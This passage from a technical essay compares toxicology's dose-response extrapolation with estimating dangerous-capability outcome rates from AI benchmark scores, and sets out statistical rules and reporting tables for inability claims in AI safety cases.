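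The result then depends on what the analyst averages. Averaging the two risks gives a dose of about 0.005 ppm for a one-in-a-million risk, while averaging the two doses, 0.5 and 0.003 ppm, gives about 0.25 ppm. The higher value dominates each average. At 0.25 ppm, the committee's formula gives a risk of about 100 in a million. A developer who averages threshold scores instead of outcome rates could make the same error.

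The same problem affects estimates of how people vary in their sensitivity to a chemical. Analysts usually assume that sensitivity follows a lognormal distribution. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* finds that other distributions fit the data equally well but give low-dose risks that differ by many orders of magnitude.

A curve can receive nearly all the weight in an average and still be misleading. In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, researchers exposed 2,073 insect larvae to bacteria in two experiments. They fitted two standard curves only to doses that infected more than 20% of the larvae, then used the better-fitting curve to estimate the risk at lower doses, which they had also measured. In the second experiment, the AIC values were 56.85 and 112.24, so the better curve would have received practically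 all the weight in an average. But averaging could not have corrected the error the curves shared, because both assume that each bacterium acts independently and these bacteria cooperate.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Toxicologists extrapolate down towards a dose of zero, where a control group shows the background rate. Crump and colleagues describe this as interpolation, because the low dose lies between zero and the tested dose. An inability claim with a threshold above all its anchors has no comparable data point beyond the threshold. The outcome rate can't exceed 100%, but nobody has observed how it rises towards that limit.

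Which curve gives the cautious estimate also depends on the direction of extrapolation. Where the true curve bends upward, a straight line from zero through the measured point overestimates the risk below that point but underestimates it above, as it did in the example with five invented anchors.

AI also lacks an agreed mechanism that could justify a linear default. The additivity argument might apply to a weak model that helps with steps people sometimes manage without AI. Where a control group occasionally succeeds, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a little more help could raise the success rate proportionally. But the increase would be proportional to the help, not to the proxy score, and only for small amounts of help. For an AI agent working alone, there may be no background rate of success. If the agent lacks a skill that the task requires, small improvements in its other skills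 may have no effect.

Proxy scores also differ from doses. A dose has a natural zero and a unit, so a safety factor of 100 has a clear meaning. Dividing a benchmark score of 60% by 100 does not give the score of a model with a hundredth of the ability. Time horizons are closer to doses because they have a unit, but a factor that is cautious for one task may not be cautious for another.

Toxicologists can also test their assumptions at lower doses by using more animals. Idahosa-Taylor found 17 relevant papers on ten DNA-damaging carcinogens, including very large studies of mice, rats and trout. An AI developer can run more trials on existing models, but can't add a stronger model as an anchor until someone builds one, and that model may be the candidate itself.

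## Inability claims that do not depend on one curve

A developer with no stronger model to test can still choose how much to assume about the curve. In the invented example with five anchors, the anchor models scored from 20 to 60 on the proxy, the highest outcome rate was 25% (10 of 40 participants succeeded), and the threshold was 50%. The table adds a third candidate, with a score of 55, and shows whether the best estimates support an inability claim under each assumption.

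| Assumption | Score 55 | Score 75 | Score 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rates never fall as scores rise | yes | undecided | undecided |
| All seven curves in the earlier table must agree | yes | yes | no |
| Prentice's link family, with an unknown shape | yes | yes | depends on the prior |
| Logit link only | yes | yes | no |

### Assuming only that outcomes do not fall

Suppose the developer assumes only that a model with a higher score has at least as high an outcome rate. Then the candidate, which scores 55, has a rate no higher than that of the anchor at 60. The anchor's 95% interval runs from 14% to 40%, so the candidate is below the 50% threshold whatever the link or predictor scale. The same anchor would not support a claim with a 30% threshold, which would require about 320 participants at the same observed rate.

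For the candidates scoring 75 and 90, the assumption gives only a lower limit of about 14%. That limit can't support an inability claim, though it can refute one whose threshold is below about 14%. Even this assumption can fail, for example if the higher-scoring model had seen the test questions in training.

Economists have studied how much such assumptions can establish. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, found that one monotonicity assumption had little power alone but gave fairly tight bounds when combined with two others. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, also considers the assumption that responses rise ever more slowly. That assumption would limit the outcome rate beyond the last anchor, but it doesn't fit the example, where the rate rises by 2.5 points between the first two anchors and by 7.5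 between the last two.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes instead that the curve's derivatives are no more extreme outside the data than inside. In a simple version for the example, the outcome rate can rise by at most 7.5 points per 10 points of score. The rate is then at most 36% at a score of 75 and 47.5% at 90, which would clear both candidates. However, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of 9 points. The assumption also fails if the true curve is logistic, because a logistic curve is steepest where the rate is 50%, which is beyond all the anchors.

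### Requiring several curves to agree

A developer can also declare a list of links and predictor scales in advance and claim inability only if every curve on the list puts the candidate below the threshold. Unlike averaging, this rule does not let low predictions offset a high one. At a score of 55, all seven curves predict about 21%. At 75, the highest prediction is 48%, just below the threshold, and at 90 it is 88%.

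The verdict depends on who chooses the list of curves. A developer who listed only the straight line and the logistic curve with a 40% ceiling could clear the candidate that scores 90. A critic could block the claim about the candidate that scores 75 by adding the Cauchy link, which the earlier table omitted because its least-squares fit was poor. If the analyst fits that link by maximum likelihood, its predictions are within 0.8 of a participant of every count, and the results are almost as probable under it as under the straight line. It then predicts 64% at a score of 75. The choice of fitting method, which few reviewers would question, therefore decides whether the claim passes.

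*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) notes that analysts running sensitivity tests tend to try convenient alternatives, and normally leave out some plausible models that would change the conclusion. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the list of curves to test, before anyone knows the candidate's score. Goodness of fit can't be the only criterion for including a curve, because one can always draw a curve that passes through every anchor and jumps just after the last one.

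The rule should also allow for sampling error. At a score of 75, the logit curve's 95% interval reaches 65%, so a developer who required every curve's upper limit to be below 50% could not clear a candidate with that score. At a score of 55, the logit interval is 14% to 31%, so that curve would meet the requirement.

### Estimating the shape of the link

Instead of listing separate links, an analyst can use a family of links and estimate its shape from the data. Aranda-Ordaz (1980), in *Transformations to Additivity for Binary Data*, proposed this one:

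g(p) = (2/λ) · (p^λ − (1 − p)^λ) / (p^λ + (1 − p)^λ)

The shape parameter λ gives the logit link as it approaches 0, nearly the probit link at about 0.38, and a straight line at 1. All these links almost coincide for outcome rates between 25% and 75%. In the example, moving λ from 0 to 1 lowers the prediction at a score of 90 from 58% to 39%. The example's data do not exclude the straight line, because its log-likelihood is at most 0.2 below the best value, and a 95% interval for λ would exclude it only if that gap reached 1.92.

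A family from the statistician Ross Prentice shows why low outcome rates contain so little information about shape. It raises the logistic curve to a power ν:

p = σ(a + bx)^ν

In the lower tail, where σ is almost exponential, this becomes

p ≈ e^(νa + νbx)

Only the products νa and νb affect this part of the curve, so halving ν and doubling both a and b leaves it unchanged. The ceiling and the intercept could offset each other in the same way in the four-parameter sigmoid. The curve approaches the log link as ν nears 0, equals the logit link at ν = 1, and approaches the log-log link as ν grows. At a score of 90, the log, logit and log-log links predict 88%, 58% and 45%.

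With so little information in the data, the prior largely determines the result. The tutorial *Generalized Beetles* uses a gamma prior for ν with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. 74% of the prior probability lies below 1, the value that gives the logit, so the prior is less neutral than its mean suggests. In the five-anchor example, this prior would push the prediction at 90 above 58%. The tutorial's own data, from beetles exposed to eight doses of poison with fitted death rates from 10% to 99%, narrowed ν to between 0.16 and 0.68.

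Aranda-Ordaz also estimated the shape parameter λ from an experiment that gave 523 beetles one of four doses of an insecticide, with death rates from 46% to 100%. The estimate was 0.58, and its 90% interval excluded the logit. But three of the four groups had death rates of about 90% or more, so the data are mostly from the upper tail, and extending the result to the lower tail relies on assuming symmetry. Stukel's family, described in the documentation on Quantargo, has a separate parameter for each tail, so anchors that are all below 50% give no information about the upper-tail parameter.

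As a rough rule, Koenker and Yoon recommend at least 500 observations for estimating the tail of their Gosset link, but the example has 200. Even with 500, their Bayesian 95% intervals depended on the prior. When the true link was the Cauchy, the intervals missed the true tail parameter in 13% of simulations under one prior and 3% under another. *A new class of flexible link functions with application to species co-occurrence* (2014) recovered a skewness parameter well in simulations with 500 and 2,000 observations.

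Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing data. Devidas, George and Zelterman (1993), in *Generalized logistic models for low—dose response data*, modelled cancer in mice with a curve of the same form as Prentice's. Adding prior knowledge of the cancer rate in unexposed animals reduced the extrapolation error at low doses. For AI, a well-measured success rate without a model could reduce the error for a threshold below the anchors, but not for one above them.

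A developer also cannot justify the logit by testing it against a wider family and finding no significant difference. Czado and Munk (1996), in *Noncanonical Links in Generalized Linear Models*, show that when the data determine the shape poorly, such a test usually keeps the default link even if that link's predictions are far from the truth. They propose a test whose null hypothesis is that the shape lies outside a tolerated range around the default, so the analyst must reject the null to validate the default. Five anchors like these could not validate the logit within any useful range.

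### Keeping one default link

The logistic curve is a reasonable default. It has only two parameters, and Aranda-Ordaz notes that the fit needs no constraints, because every value of a + bx gives a valid probability. If all developers use it with the same predictor, they can compare slopes across studies. Czado and Munk note that estimating the link makes the other parameters less certain and harder to interpret, sometimes while barely changing the predictions. The logistic curve with a shared slope also did best in METR's held-out comparison, although that comparison tested interpolation rather than extrapolation.

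The argument against a default link is that readers can mistake its assumed tail for a result. In the example, a reported 58% outcome rate for the candidate at 90 would look like a measurement, although no study found a rate above 25%. Koenker and Yoon illustrate the danger with partly artificial data on workers who quit their jobs. The Akaike information criterion, for which lower is better, was 747 for the logit, 749 for the probit and 732 for a Gosset link with very heavy tails. The probit and Gosset fits ranked the workers almost identically but gave them very different probabilities of quitting.

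A developer who keeps one link should therefore justify it by how attempts succeed or fail, which helps only if the mechanism is specific enough. For example, the earlier curve s^k describes a task of k independent steps, where s is the proxy score. When fitted to the five anchors, the curve has k = 2.3 and predicts 51% at a score of 75 and 78% at 90, so neither candidate passes.

Suppose some attempts fail for reasons no model could fix, so the outcome rate is c · s^k. This curve predicts 32% and 42%, so both candidates pass. It reaches only 49.5% at a perfect score, so every possible model would pass. Its log-likelihood is less than 1 higher than the simpler curve's, so the anchors don't show which curve is right. A developer who relies on this mechanism would need separate evidence that a perfect proxy score doesn't guarantee success.

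King and Zeng explain why fit cannot settle such choices far from the data. Suppose two curves agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At a distance D from the centre, their predictions can differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) · D

In the example, the logit curve's steepest slope is 1.16 percentage points per point of score, and the straight line's slope is 0.5. At a score of 90, 50 points from the centre, the limit on the gap between them is 83 percentage points, while the actual gap is 19. The theorem therefore gives only the maximum possible gap between two curves. But that maximum grows with distance from the centre, however well both curves fit the data. King and Zeng conclude that searching for a better model is futile "without better data, better theory, or a different counterfactual question".

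They also suggest counting the observations near the case in question, where "near" means within roughly the average distance between pairs of observations. In the example this distance is 20 points, so three anchors are near the candidate at 55, one is near the candidate at 75, and none is near the candidate at 90.

### Would such rules bar every frontier model?

Developers could object that a new frontier model usually scores above every anchor, so rules with few assumptions would bar every inability claim about it. King and Zeng faced a similar complaint from Sambanis and Michaelides, who proposed less restrictive measures. King and Zeng accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009) that their measures may be too conservative if the assumptions behind the alternatives are true. But researchers can't test those assumptions with observational data and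 are usually not certain of them.

The objection is correct about the rule that outcomes never fall, which can't show that a model scoring above the last anchor is below the threshold. But agreement between curves can support that claim when the extrapolation is short. At a score of 65, all the curves discussed here, including the Cauchy and both multi-step curves, predict between 26% and 37%, and the upper end of the logit interval is about 47%, still below the threshold. Many new models are also smaller or cheaper than the best existing one and score within the range of the anchors.

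A more permissive rule would not supply the missing evidence for the candidate at 90. The developer can still release the model, but it has to argue that its safeguards are adequate, as Anthropic does for the lower of its two biological thresholds.

New statistical methods may eventually allow longer extrapolations. *Engression* (2023) presents a method for curves that only rise. It assumes that random variation acts on the predictor before the curve converts it to an outcome. Some models that score 60 would then perform like models that score 65, so the spread of outcomes at 60 would contain information about the curve above 60. To use this, a developer would need many models with similar scores and an outcome measured more finely than success or failure. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method by Buriticá and Engelke that controls the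 relative error only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

### Bringing the threshold into range

Changing the study can help more than changing the curve. When the old test has saturated, a harder proxy can separate strong models again, but it doesn't change the anchors' outcome rates, so the threshold in the example would still be twice the highest observed rate.

A harder proxy can avoid this extrapolation if nobody can succeed at the harmful task without first succeeding at the proxy. The outcome rate then can't exceed the proxy's success rate for the same users and tools. If they succeed at the proxy in 10% of attempts, the candidate is below a 50% threshold regardless of which curve links proxy scores to outcomes. However, experts have to build the test and show that attackers can't bypass it. To compare the candidate with the old anchor models, the developer also has to retest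 those models, which is impossible if they are no longer available.

When the threshold is too low to measure, it helps to measure an intermediate outcome with a higher success rate. Suppose a task has two stages, and 10% of participants complete each. If success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the other, 1% complete both. Two trials of 100 participants each, one for each stage, would estimate this 1% about as precisely as one trial of the whole task with 550 participants.

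This saving depends on success at one stage being independent of success at the other. If the same skilled 10% of participants succeed at both stages, the true overall rate is 10%, not the estimated 1%. Without assuming independence, the trials show only that the overall rate is no higher than the rate at the harder stage. The developer has therefore replaced an assumption about the link function with one about how the stages combine. The new assumption is easier to test, for example by having some participants attempt both stages.

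The most direct solution is to measure a new anchor near the threshold or at the candidate's score. Suppose 40 participants use a model that scores 90. The 95% interval for their success rate would stay below 50% only if at most 13 of them succeeded. Even if the true rate were 39%, as the straight line predicts, a trial of this size would have only about a 27% chance of getting that result. With about 150 participants, the chance of keeping the interval below 50% would rise to 80%.

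That is nearly as many people as in both arms combined of the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues. If no other model scores that high, the developer has to test the candidate directly and either delay its release or rely on safeguards in the meantime. The result would also serve as an anchor for later models with lower scores.

### What a safety case should report

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues records the conditions of an argument as side-claims and the ways it could fail as *defeaters*. Assumptions such as the choice of link are side-claims, and a rival curve that fits the anchors but puts the candidate above the threshold is a defeater. The template also includes a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change, and a new anchor study should trigger a revision.

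For the candidate at 75, the developer's entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | logit, as a default; no evidence for a specific mechanism |
| Predictor scale | raw percentage |
| Fixed limits | floor 0%, ceiling 100%; neither measured |
| Distance from the last anchor | 15 points, or 38% of the range of anchor scores |
| Highest observed outcome rate | 25%, against a threshold of 50% |
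| Threshold score under the chosen curve | 83 |
| Rival threshold scores below 75 | Cauchy 70; s^k 74 |
| Rival threshold scores above 75 | log 76; complementary log-log 80; logit on log-odds 81; probit 88; log-log 97 |
| Rival curves that never reach the threshold | straight line; logistic with a 40% ceiling; c · s^k |

Two of the ten rival curves put this candidate above the threshold. To defend the inability claim, the developer would have to show that unusually easy attempts are rarer than the Cauchy curve implies, and that a perfect proxy score would not guarantee success. Both are questions about the task that experts can investigate without choosing a link function.
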